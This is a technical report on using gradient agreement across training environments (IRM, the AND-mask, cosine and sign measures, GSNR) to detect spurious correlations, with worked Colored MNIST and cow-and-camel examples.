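# Using gradient agreement across training environments to detect spurious correlations

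## Environments, spurious features and the averaged gradient

Gradient agreement is a machine learning technique for judging whether a model has learned patterns that will hold outside its training data. The researcher divides the training data by source, works out how each part alone would change the model, and compares the changes. If the changes all go in the same direction, the pattern behind them may be general, but if their directions differ, the model may be learning a quirk of one source. The technique grew out of statistical work on cause and effect, and since 2020 researchers have built it into training methods for image classifiers and, more recently, language models.

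### How a network learns from several sources

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on the training examples. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. A negative entry means that increasing the weight slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

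An environment is a subset of the training data collected under one set of conditions: one hospital, one camera, one year. Many papers say "domain" for the same thing. Write $L_e(\theta)$ for the average loss on environment $e$ when the weights are $\theta$. Its gradient, $\nabla L_e(\theta)$, is the environment gradient. Ordinary training never looks at these separately. It minimises the average loss over all $E$ environments together, so each step is

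$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\nabla L_e(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is pooled training; the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

### Cows, camels and chess books

The usual example of a spurious correlation comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture, and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network can reduce its training loss by telling pasture from desert, but it then fails on a cow standing on a sandy beach.

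The cow-and-camel example is a thought experiment, though it is sometimes reported as a finding. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) credits a trained cow-and-camel network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but Beery and her colleagues did not train one. They ran a few cow photographs through a commercial image tagger, which recognised cows on alpine pasture and missed or poorly labelled cows by the sea. Their measurements came from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier of 15 animal categories got 19.06% of new pictures wrong at the locations where it had trained, and 41.04% wrong at locations absent from its training data. Background is a likely cause of the gap, but it can't be the only one, because when the pictures were cropped to the animal, error fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, and the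 second figure was still more than double the first.

The cow's shape is an invariant feature: its relation to the label is the same in every environment, including unseen ones. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, write this as

$$P(Y \mid h(X), e) = P(Y \mid h(X)),$$

where $X$ is the input, $h(X)$ the feature and $Y$ the label. For anyone who already knows the feature, learning which environment the picture came from adds nothing about the label. Grass is a spurious feature. It predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments.

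Both definitions depend on which environments are included. Koyama and Yamaguchi point out that if every animal were always photographed in its own habitat, the background would be a good clue, and ignoring it would make a model perform worse. If the environments included photographs taken in total darkness, even the animal's appearance would no longer be invariant.

Invariant and spurious features both predict the label, so inspecting the inputs does not help tell them apart. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes this point with Waterbirds, a dataset in which the bird's body is the invariant feature and the land or water behind it is the spurious one. Comparing environments is one way to distinguish them, but standard practice discards the information needed for this comparison early. Arjovsky et al. give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled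 digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes, which removed the record of what stays stable from writer to writer.

*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a second illustration, using two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one book, red arrows show the correct moves. In the other, a previous owner has written in the solutions by hand. A learner could get through both by following the arrows in the first and reading the handwriting in the second, or could learn to play chess. Either approach works on further puzzles from the same two books, but only a learner who knows chess can solve puzzles from a third. Comparing what each book teaches on its own distinguishes the two approaches, because either book alone could teach chess, whereas each shortcut can be learned from only one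 of them.

### What the average hides

Pooled training combines the two books into one dataset. The following small example shows what information this loses. Its numbers are invented, and the arithmetic doesn't come from a published paper.

A model scores each photograph as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The shape feature $x_1$ is +1 if the outline looks like a cow and −1 if it looks like a camel. The background feature $x_2$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal numbers of each. The loss is half the squared difference between score and label. The outlines are blurry, so shape matches the label in 60% of photographs in each environment. Background matches the label in 90% of photographs in environment A and 40% in environment B. For a given animal, errors in shape and background are independent. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient entry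 for each feature is the share of photographs in which the feature mismatches the label minus the share in which it matches.

| | Shape matches | Background matches | Gradient (shape, background) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 60% | 90% | (−0.2, −0.8) |
| Environment B | 60% | 40% | (−0.2, +0.2) |
| Average | 60% | 65% | (−0.2, −0.3) |

The pooled step raises both weights, and raises the background weight more. The averaged gradient, (−0.2, −0.3), does not show that environment B on its own would have lowered the background weight. Suppose instead that background had matched the label in 65% of photographs in both environments. Each environment gradient would then be (−0.2, −0.3), and so would the average. The pooled loss is identical in the two cases at every setting of the weights, so gradient descent on it would follow the same path and stop at the same place whether the background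 cue holds steady across environments or reverses.

Training stops at weights of about 0.18 for shape and 0.29 for background, so the model follows background whenever the two features disagree. It classifies 65% of the training photographs correctly, while a model using shape alone would get 60%. In a new environment where background matches the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy drops to 10%, while the shape-only model would still get 60%.

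Parascandolo and colleagues describe averaging gradients as a logical OR, because a change enters the pooled update if any environment supports it strongly enough. They draw a loss surface for two examples with two equally deep minima. Gradient descent on either example alone can reach the first minimum, but the second appears only after averaging. They call solutions like the second "patchwork". Averaging is used because it reduces the pooled loss quickly. Their remedy, the AND-mask, blocks updates to weights where the environments' gradients disagree in sign, which gives up some of that speed.

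### From causal inference to invariant risk minimisation

Statisticians compared environments before anyone compared gradients across them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the property that, given the values of all its direct causes, a target variable follows the same distribution in every environment, provided that the change of environment does not act on the target itself. Its method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to search for the causes. It tests subsets of the candidate variables, and a subset passes if a single linear model, with one set of coefficients and one error distribution, can fit all the environments. The method reports only the variables that belong to every passing subset.

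The method is deliberately cautious. If the environments are all alike, too many subsets pass and they share few or no variables, so the method identifies few or no causes. It also needs a list of meaningful variables to choose from, but a photograph provides only pixels, which individually cause very little. The number of subsets doubles with each variable added.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the comparison and drops the list. The network learns a representation $\Phi$, a transformation of the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ makes the prediction from those features. The condition is that one classifier be optimal in every environment at once:

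$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

If the representation includes grass, how much a classifier should rely on it differs between a country where 80% of cows stand on grass and one where 90% do, so no single classifier is best in both. IRM minimizes total loss over the representations for which one classifier is best in every environment.

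A regression example in the same paper shows how faint the signal may be. In it, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The two environments differ in the variance of $X_1$ and the variance of the noise in $Y$; both variances are 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from its cause gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting $Y$ from its effect gives, by the paper's formula, about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Only the first relation is invariant, but the difference could be easy to miss with noisy data from two environments.

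Searching over representations while solving for the best classifier in each environment is hard, so Arjovsky's group replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ L_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, L_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient with respect to $w$ shows whether the loss in environment $e$ would fall if every output were scaled up or down slightly. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradient penalty relative to accuracy.

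In the cow example, the weights that pooled training reaches give a slope of −0.13 in environment A and +0.13 in environment B, so larger outputs would lower the loss in A and raise it in B. The average slope is zero, which is why pooled training stops there. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they cannot cancel. The penalty is zero at only two settings of the weights. One is 0.2 for shape and zero for background, which is the desired solution. The other is zero for both, which gives a model that ignores its input, but the ordinary loss term in the objective penalizes this setting.

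Arjovsky and colleagues tested the IRM penalty on Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST with colour added as a spurious feature. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a model using digit shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A model trained on the pooled environments reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set, while a model trained with IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

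That effect is large, but the problem was designed to show it, with two environments that differ in precisely the right respect. IRM still depends on such differences. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states that the method needs spurious correlations to vary across the training environments, and its experiments use training sets built to make them vary. The original guarantee covers only linear models, and the 2019 paper leaves the nonlinear case open.

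### The hypothesis about gradients

IRM uses one slope per environment. Later methods compare the environment gradients across all the network's weights, on the hypothesis that invariant features produce gradients that agree across environments and spurious features produce gradients that differ. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, offer a current version of this hypothesis as intuition. They write that when environment gradients point in similar directions, the shared direction captures invariant features, and when the gradients conflict, they pull the model towards shortcuts particular to one environment.

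Researchers have not settled how much difference counts as disagreement. Parascandolo and colleagues set a stricter standard than IRM. They would treat every photograph as its own environment, which makes the second country unnecessary. Grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures, so it cannot be what makes something a cow, while the cow itself should be in all of them. They concede that a few pictures labelled "cow" with no cow in them could lead the model to discard the cow as well.

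*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) turns the hypothesis into a formal assumption about signs. For every spurious direction among the weights, at least two environments must have gradients of opposite sign at the point where pooled training ends. The choice of point matters because the signs can agree elsewhere. Suppose the two countries with grass behind 80% and 90% of their cows have sand behind the same percentages of their camels. With shape matching 60% of the time as before, the gradients at zero weights are (−0.2, −0.6) and (−0.2, −0.8). The spurious feature's gradients, −0.6 and −0.8, differ in size but have the same sign.

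The opposite problem arises at the end of pooled training, where the average gradient is zero. With two equally weighted environments, the two gradients must then be exact opposites, so every nonzero entry has opposite signs in the two environments, even for invariant features. In the example with environments A and B, the shape entries at that point are +0.03 and −0.03, and the background entries are −0.48 and +0.48. A sign test would reject both features, although the disagreement over background is more than sixteen times as large.

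## Measuring agreement and conflict between gradients

A sign test is one of several ways to compare gradients from different environments, and each leaves out something different. Most of the others are based on how a small training step on one environment changes the loss on another.

### How a step on one environment changes the loss on another

Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of environments A and B at the current weights $\theta$. A training step on A alone moves the weights to $\theta-\eta g_A$. For a small step, B's loss changes by each entry of $g_B$ times the distance that weight moves, summed over the weights:

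$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)\;\approx\; L_B(\theta)-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B,\qquad g_A\cdot g_B=\sum_j g_{A,j}\,g_{B,j}.$$

The sum on the right is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, a step on A lowers B's loss by about $\eta$ times the inner product. If it is negative, the step raises B's loss, and the gradients are in conflict. Gradient surgery methods detect such conflicts and alter the gradients before the update. A step on B changes A's loss by about the same amount.

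The formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores the curvature of B's loss. The effect of curvature grows with $\eta^2$ and can outweigh the inner product when the inner product is close to zero. The formula also assumes a plain gradient step. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient entry separately, as Parascandolo and colleagues point out. Each product in the sum then gets its own factor, and the total can change sign.

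### Five measures and what they leave out

The inner product depends on length as well as direction. If the loss in one environment is simply larger, perhaps because its photographs are harder, its gradient tends to be longer and the inner product grows with it. Dividing by both lengths removes this effect and gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

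The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are orthogonal. Its drawback is that it ignores magnitude, so two tiny gradients near the end of training count as much as two large ones at the start.

Both numbers also lose location. They add up the contributions of all the weights, so mild agreement on a million weights can hide a strong conflict on a hundred. Sign agreement keeps the weights apart. For weight $j$ and $E$ environments, Parascandolo and colleagues compute

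$$\frac{1}{E}\Big|\sum_{e}\operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big|,$$

which is 1 if every environment gradient has the same sign on that weight and 0 if they split evenly. With ten environments, a split of nine to one gives 0.8. This measure ignores size altogether: gradients of −0.8 and −0.001 agree as fully as −0.8 and −0.8.

Another option is to measure how far apart the gradients are. With $\bar g$ for their average, the between-environment variance is

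$$V=\frac{1}{E}\sum_e\|g_e-\bar g\|^2,$$

and for two environments it equals a quarter of the squared distance between the gradients. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, divide earlier training methods along this line, into those that use inner products and those that use distances. The choice matters because a distance counts two gradients as different when they point the same way and one is merely longer. It also shrinks whenever all the gradients shrink, whatever their directions. The between-environment variance should not be confused with the spread of single-example gradients inside one environment, which *Fishr* (2021) compares from one environment to the next.

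The last measure combines average and spread, weight by weight. Chowdhury and Terejanu (2024), in *CGLearn*, divide the mean of the environment gradients on a weight by their standard deviation and take the absolute value:

$$C_j=\left|\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right|,\qquad \mu_j=\frac1E\sum_e g_{e,j},\qquad \sigma_j=\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_e (g_{e,j}-\mu_j)^2}.$$

Unlike a sign test, this ratio reflects the large difference between −0.8 and −0.001. Multiplying all the gradients by the same number doesn't change the ratio. It requires a threshold, but no value is a natural choice. Chowdhury and Terejanu try 0.25, 1, 4, 16 and 64 and keep whichever works best on a validation environment.

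### A running example from Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the set of coloured digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM, is useful for comparing the measures because its designers set every correlation in it. They flipped a quarter of the labels, then chose each digit's colour based on the resulting label. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, but at test time the correlation between colour and label is reversed. A network they trained on grayscale copies was 73.5% accurate in training and 73.0% at test.

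*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits of input, one for the digit's shape (which group it belongs to) and one for its colour. We can use this version instead of the cows and camels from here on. The label $y$, shape $x_1$ and colour $x_2$ are each +1 or −1. Both labels are equally common, and shape and colour are independent given the label. The score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the loss is half the squared error, as before.

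For variables like these, the correlation with the label is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. Shape matches 75% of the time, so its correlation is 0.5 everywhere. Colour matches 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, which gives correlations of 0.8 in environment A, 0.6 in environment B and −0.8 in the test environment. If $c_e$ is the colour correlation in environment $e$, the environment gradient is

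$$g_e=\big(w_1+0.5\,c_e\,w_2-0.5,\;\; w_2+0.5\,c_e\,w_1-c_e\big).$$

The terms with $0.5\,c_e$ appear because shape and colour both follow the label and therefore correlate with each other. The figures in the table are calculated from these settings, and no published paper reports them. In the last row, B's colour correlation is −0.4 instead of 0.6.

| Weights (shape, colour) | Gradient in A | Gradient in B | Inner product | Cosine | Between-environment variance |
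|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.8) | (−0.5, −0.6) | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.0100 |
| Pooled optimum (0.29, 0.60) | (+0.030, −0.085) | (−0.030, +0.085) | −0.0082 | −1 | 0.0082 |
| Shape only (0.5, 0) | (0, −0.60) | (0, −0.45) | 0.27 | 1 | 0.0056 |
| Start (0, 0), colour −0.4 in B | (−0.5, −0.8) | (−0.5, +0.4) | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.3600 |

At the start, the two gradients are less than eight degrees apart. To first order, a step of size 0.1 on A is predicted to lower B's loss by 0.073; with curvature included, the exact figure is 0.067. The signs agree on both weights. Only measures that depend on size show a difference on colour, and it is small. The mean-to-deviation ratio is 7 for colour and infinite for shape, where the standard deviation is zero. Colour would therefore pass a threshold of 4 but fail one of 16.

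The gradients in A and B have a cosine of 0.99, but the gradient in the test environment at the same point is (−0.5, +0.8). Its inner product with the pooled gradient, (−0.5, −0.7), is −0.31, so the first pooled step raises the test loss. The agreement between A and B is therefore no evidence that the gradient in an unseen environment would point in the same direction.

At the pooled optimum the gradients are exactly opposite on both weights, as they always are with two environments. With more environments they must still add up to zero, and squaring that sum shows that

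$$\sum_{e<f} g_e\cdot g_f=-\tfrac12\sum_e\|g_e\|^2 .$$

At the end of pooled training, the environments' gradients sum to zero, so the inner products between pairs of them are negative on average unless every gradient is zero. If the gradients all have the same length, the average cosine for $E$ environments is $-1/(E-1)$, which is −1 for two environments and −0.5 for three. A strongly negative cosine at this point follows from the algebra, so it isn't by itself evidence of a spurious feature.

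A researcher would want the shape-only model, but at its weights the gradients from training environments A and B agree perfectly on adding colour, because colour helps in both. Pooled training that started from this model would therefore move away from it at the first step. The IRM penalty, by contrast, is zero there, because the best scale for a model that ignores colour is the same in A and B.

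The technique is best suited to the situation in the last row, where the colour correlation reverses between the training environments. At the start, the gradients conflict in sign on colour but agree on shape. Even so, the inner product is only just negative. If the colour correlation in B were −0.3 instead of −0.4, the inner product would be +0.01, because the agreement on shape would outweigh the conflict on colour.

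The variance column ranks the four cases differently from the cosine. At the pooled optimum, the gradients point in opposite directions but are small, so the variance is nearly the same as at the start, even though the cosine falls from 0.99 to −1.

### The choice of weights affects the answer

Sign agreement and the mean-to-deviation ratio measure agreement one weight at a time. A model can often make the same predictions with a different set of weights, and these measures can give different results for those weights.

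If the model in the last row of the table receives the inputs $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ instead of shape and colour, it can still represent the same functions. The gradients at zero become (−0.92, +0.21) in A and (−0.07, −0.64) in B, which agree in sign on the first weight and disagree on the second. But the first input is an equal mixture of shape and colour, so a sign test that previously isolated the spurious feature now lets half of it through.

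This change is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, so the inner product and cosine stay the same. Rescaling a feature can change both. If colour is coded as ±10 instead of ±1, the gradient entries for colour become ten times as large and the cosine falls from −0.12 to −0.98, but signs and mean-to-deviation ratios stay the same.

Some experiments have tested the effect of mixing. Arjovsky and colleagues built synthetic regression problems in which the model receives causes and effects of the target either as separate inputs or scrambled together by an orthogonal matrix. Chowdhury and Terejanu reused this design, and in one set of tests they drew all the data from a single environment and compared gradients across subsamples of it. Their method's error on the causal variables was lower than that of pooled training by 0.29, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.08 in the four unscrambled versions, and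 by 0.21, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05 in the scrambled ones. (These differences were calculated for this report and do not appear in their paper.) The gain is smaller with scrambled inputs in all four cases, as expected of a test that depends on the choice of coordinates. But the spread between trials is about as large as the gains themselves, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The difficulty is harder to avoid in neural networks, because a network that reads pixels usually has no single weight for colour. Chowdhury and Terejanu apply their test only in the first layer, where each group of weights belongs to one input variable. They compare the length of each group's gradient across environments. This works best when the inputs are meaningful variables, such as the columns of a table.

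A ratio computed from gradient lengths also ignores the gradients' signs. At the pooled optimum in the running example, the colour gradients are −0.085 and +0.085. Their lengths are equal, so the spread is zero and the ratio indicates perfect consistency, even though the ratio computed from the signed gradients is zero.

### Earlier work on single examples

Researchers measured gradient agreement between single examples before they compared environments. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) applied the first-order calculation above to two examples instead of two environments. They call a network stiff if a gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on another. One version of their measure averages the sign of the gradients' inner product over pairs of examples, and the other averages the cosine. The sign is that of the whole inner product, not of the gradient for each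 weight.

They trained a network to some stage, froze its weights, and computed gradients for pairs of images drawn from a fixed set, typically about 500 images for a ten-class dataset and 3,000 for a hundred-class one. They paired images within the training set, within the validation set, and across the two. The networks included small fully connected and convolutional networks and a ResNet, and the images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR. They also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

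On Fashion-MNIST, a gradient step on one image at first helped only images of the same class. As training went on, it began to help other classes too, which Fort and colleagues take as a sign that the network was learning more general features. Once the network started to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero, eventually even within a class. The fall was visible between pairs of training images, so Fort and colleagues suggest that researchers could use it to decide when to stop training. In BERT, stiffness between classes instead began below zero and rose towards it.

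They found that a ResNet trained to sort CIFAR-100 into its 100 classes had higher stiffness between classes from the same broader category, even though its training labels did not include those categories. Stiffness also decreased with distance between images, and a higher learning rate shortened the distance over which a gradient step on one image reduced the loss on another. The learning rate is therefore a possible confounder when comparing gradient agreement between two training runs.

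Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, studied single examples one weight at a time. Their gradient signal-to-noise ratio, or GSNR, is

$$r_j=\frac{\tilde g_j^{\,2}}{\rho_j^2},$$

where $\tilde g_j$ is the mean gradient on weight $j$ over the data distribution and $\rho_j^2$ is its variance from example to example. It resembles the square of the mean-to-deviation ratio, with examples in the place of environments.

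They connect it to generalization by asking how much of a training step's benefit carries over to new data. The average gradient of $n$ training examples is the true mean plus noise of variance $\rho_j^2/n$. A step along this average lowers the training loss by $\eta$ times its squared length, noise included. The noise in a fresh test set is independent, so it contributes nothing on average to the inner product, and the expected fall in test loss is only $\eta\|\tilde g\|^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

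$$R=\frac{\|\tilde g\|^2}{\|\tilde g\|^2+\frac1n\sum_j\rho_j^2}.$$

In environment A of the running example, at zero weights, $\|\tilde g\|^2$ is 0.89 and the variances add up to 1.11. The test loss falls 45% as fast as the training loss with one training image, and 89% as fast with ten.

The derivation assumes that the gradients on training and test data follow the same distribution, which stops being true as the model fits its training set. Liu and colleagues checked the formula on MNIST with training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, different network widths, and up to half the labels randomised. Early in training, the two sides of the formula nearly matched. Later they matched less closely but remained highly correlated.

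They also tracked GSNR during training on CIFAR. With real labels it rose early and stayed high, but with randomised labels it stayed low, even though the network eventually fitted those labels perfectly. The average share of examples with the same gradient sign on a weight rose from about 50% to about 56%. Since successful learning involved only this modest majority, requiring near-unanimity may be too strict when each photograph is treated as its own environment.

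Neither GSNR nor stiffness was designed to separate invariant from spurious features, and the running example shows why they are unreliable for this. The GSNR for shape is 0.33 in both environments, while for colour it is 1.78 in A and 0.56 in B. Colour has the more consistent gradient in each environment because it is the better predictor there, and only a comparison between A and B ranks shape higher. Stiffness within A also mostly reflects colour, which at zero weights accounts for 72% of the average inner product between two images.

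*Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) extends GSNR to training on several environments. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) lists other uses in model compression and network architecture design, but describes GSNR as relatively underexplored.

### Noise in the measurements

The environment gradients in the table are exact. In practice, researchers estimate them from a batch of examples, and the estimation error can be larger than the differences between the environments' gradients.

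High dimension is one reason the cosine between two gradients is hard to interpret. The inner product of two random vectors is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so with $p$ weights it grows roughly as $\sqrt p$, while the product of the lengths grows as $p$. The cosine of two random directions therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt p$, or 0.001 for a million weights. Unrelated gradients in a large network are thus almost orthogonal, and a cosine of 0.05 may be a real effect. However, real gradients concentrate in far fewer directions than a network has weights, which makes chance cosines larger than $1/\sqrt p$.

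Batch noise pushes the cosine towards zero as well. The noise in A's batch is independent of the noise in B's, so the inner product is right on average. But the noise makes both gradients longer, and the cosine divides by their lengths. If the noise in each gradient has nine times the squared length of the signal, the measured cosine will be about a tenth of the true one. This shrinks conflict as much as agreement, so a true cosine of −0.8 would appear as about −0.08.

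The running example shows this effect. At zero weights, every single-image gradient is (±1, ±1), with length $\sqrt2$. The gradients of one image from A and one from B have an average inner product of 0.73, the same as the gradients of the full environments. Dividing by the two lengths halves this, so their average cosine is 0.37, compared with 0.99 for the full environments.

Noise also inflates the between-environment variance. With 32 images from each environment, the measured variance at the start would average about 0.030, of which only 0.010 is a real difference between A and B. Noise can also make signs agree by chance. If the gradients on a weight are pure noise, two environments will have the same sign half the time, five will all agree one time in 16, and ten will all agree one time in 512. With two training environments, as in Colored MNIST, a matching sign on one weight is therefore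 very weak evidence.

A simple check is to compute the cosine between the gradients of two separate batches from the same environment. If that is also near zero, the batches are too small for a comparison between environments to be informative.

Recent work on language models deals with the noise by averaging over time. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for choosing what a model should train on next from several subject areas. The method scales each area's gradients to the same length before accumulating them, so that one unusually large gradient doesn't dominate for many steps, and then smooths the cosines. The smoothed cosines are still uniformly small, and the method relies on how the areas rank against one another.

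A single reading of the cosine between two gradients is hard to interpret because it can have the opposite sign from the average. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) reports cosines between the gradients of two training losses, taken every 100 steps. With one setting of the losses, the average was 0.026 and 35% of the readings were negative. With another, the average was 0.021 and 41% were negative. These gradients came from two objectives for one model, not from two environments.

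### Conflict over the course of training

In the running example, the cosine falls from 0.99 to −1 during pooled training. Experiments with real images show a similar shift from agreement to conflict. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization*, Ding, Liang and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss on each training environment for TerraIncognita, a benchmark made from Beery and colleagues' wildlife-camera pictures. From the middle of pooled training onwards, when the loss fell for one location, it tended to rise for another. They see this as a basic feature of training on several sources. One should expect it near any minimum of an average loss, with or without spurious features.

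The meaning of a measurement therefore depends on when it is taken. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) compute the cosines between datasets once, before fine-tuning, and use them to decide which datasets to train on separately. Measuring once saves computation and is sensible for their purpose, but in the running example a single early measurement would have found no conflict.

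Do and colleagues tracked the angles between the model's update and each environment's gradient during training on Colored MNIST and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They compared pooled training with Fish, a method meant to increase the inner products between environment gradients. Under Fish, the angles fluctuated considerably, and the researchers saw no significant improvement over pooled training. They attributed this to using a version of Fish that visits the environments one after another.

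The most detailed recent measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a language model with four billion weights on mathematics, programming, question answering and creative writing. When they trained on all four together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout. When they separated the gradient by layer and module, they found steady conflict in some attention and feed-forward modules and steady agreement in others, which had averaged out in the full-model cosine.

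When they trained on the subjects in sequence, the mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 after question answering and to 57.66 after creative writing. The near-zero cosines were measured in the joint run, so they can't be compared directly with this drop. The subjects are also different tasks, so conflict between them doesn't indicate a spurious feature. Still, the drop raises the question of how training on one subject can hurt another when their gradients appear unrelated.

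Their answer is curvature. If training on a later subject moves the weights by $\delta$, the loss on the earlier subject A changes by exactly

$$g_A\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\bar H_A\,\delta,$$

where $\bar H_A$ is a weighted average of A's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, along the path. After training on A, its gradient is close to zero, so the first term is small whatever the direction of the move. The same thing happens in the running example at the weights that are best for environment B alone. B's gradient is zero there, its inner product with A's gradient is zero, and every step on A raises B's loss.

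Two further experiments support this account. The mathematics loss curved four to seven times as sharply along a selected part of the later weight changes as along random directions of matched size. Undoing a small, selected part of the changes made during question-answering training recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy and had little effect on question answering.

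## Masking weights on which environments disagree

A gradient mask multiplies each entry of the averaged gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 before the weights are updated. The factor is at or near 1 if the environments' gradients agree on a weight, so that weight trains as usual, and at or near 0 if they disagree, so the weight changes little or not at all. The AND-mask of Parascandolo and colleagues is the simplest such rule, and most of the others are attempts to fix its flaws.

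### From the average to the geometric mean

Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR and the geometric mean (the $d$-th root of the product of $d$ numbers) to a logical AND, because a product is large only if all its factors are. If two environments give gradients of −0.8 and −0.001 for the same weight, the average is about −0.4, so the weight gets a large update even though almost all of it comes from one environment. The geometric mean of the gradients' magnitudes, with the negative sign restored, is about −0.03.

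The formal argument for the geometric mean comes from curvature. Suppose environments A and B share a minimum $\theta^*$, and that near it each loss is a bowl whose axes line up with the weights. The gradient of environment $e$ on weight $j$ is then

$$g_{e,j}=\lambda_{e,j}\,(\theta_j-\theta^*_j),$$

where $\lambda_{e,j}$ is the positive curvature of that environment's loss along the weight. If the curvature is 0.05 in A and 1 in B, the average is 0.53 and the geometric mean is 0.22. A step along the geometric mean is therefore slower in directions where the two bowls have different shapes, and Parascandolo's group links such differences to a score for how inconsistent a minimum is across environments.

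The same paper gives four reasons why the geometric mean makes a poor training rule. It is undefined when the gradients' signs differ across environments, which happens often in neural networks. A zero gradient in one environment stops the weight from updating. Multiplying many small numbers safely requires logarithms, which slows training. Finally, an optimiser such as Adam rescales every entry anyway, so the sizes of the means would be lost and only the zeros would remain.

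The AND-mask blocks the update to a weight if too few environments' gradients agree in sign, and otherwise uses the ordinary average. It ignores how much the gradients differ in size. This takes little compute, but the argument that motivated the rule no longer supports it. In the formula above, every environment's gradient on a weight has the same sign, because the curvatures are positive and the minimum is shared. A sign test would therefore never block an update in that setting, however much the curvatures differ. The mask acts only where the environments' losses are minimized at different values of a weight, which the curvature argument doesn't cover.

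### The sign rule and its threshold

For $d$ environments and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the mask for weight $j$ is

$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_e \operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\big|\ge \tau d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the update is $\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,m_j\,\bar g_j$, where $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient on the weight. At $\tau=0$ nothing is blocked and the rule is pooled training. At $\tau=1$ the environments must be unanimous. In general at least $\tfrac d2(1+\tau)$ of them must agree, so ten environments with $\tau=0.8$ need nine matching signs.

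With few environments, most choices of the threshold $\tau$ have the same effect. The gradient signs from two environments either agree or cancel, so any $\tau$ above zero requires unanimity. With three, the split is three to none or two to one, so any $\tau$ above one third also does. Benchmarks with two or three training environments are common, and on those the AND-mask either requires unanimity or masks nothing.

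Masking also shrinks the update, so Parascandolo and colleagues often found it useful to scale up the entries that pass the mask in each layer. If a layer has 1,000 weights and 100 pass, they multiply those 100 entries by ten.

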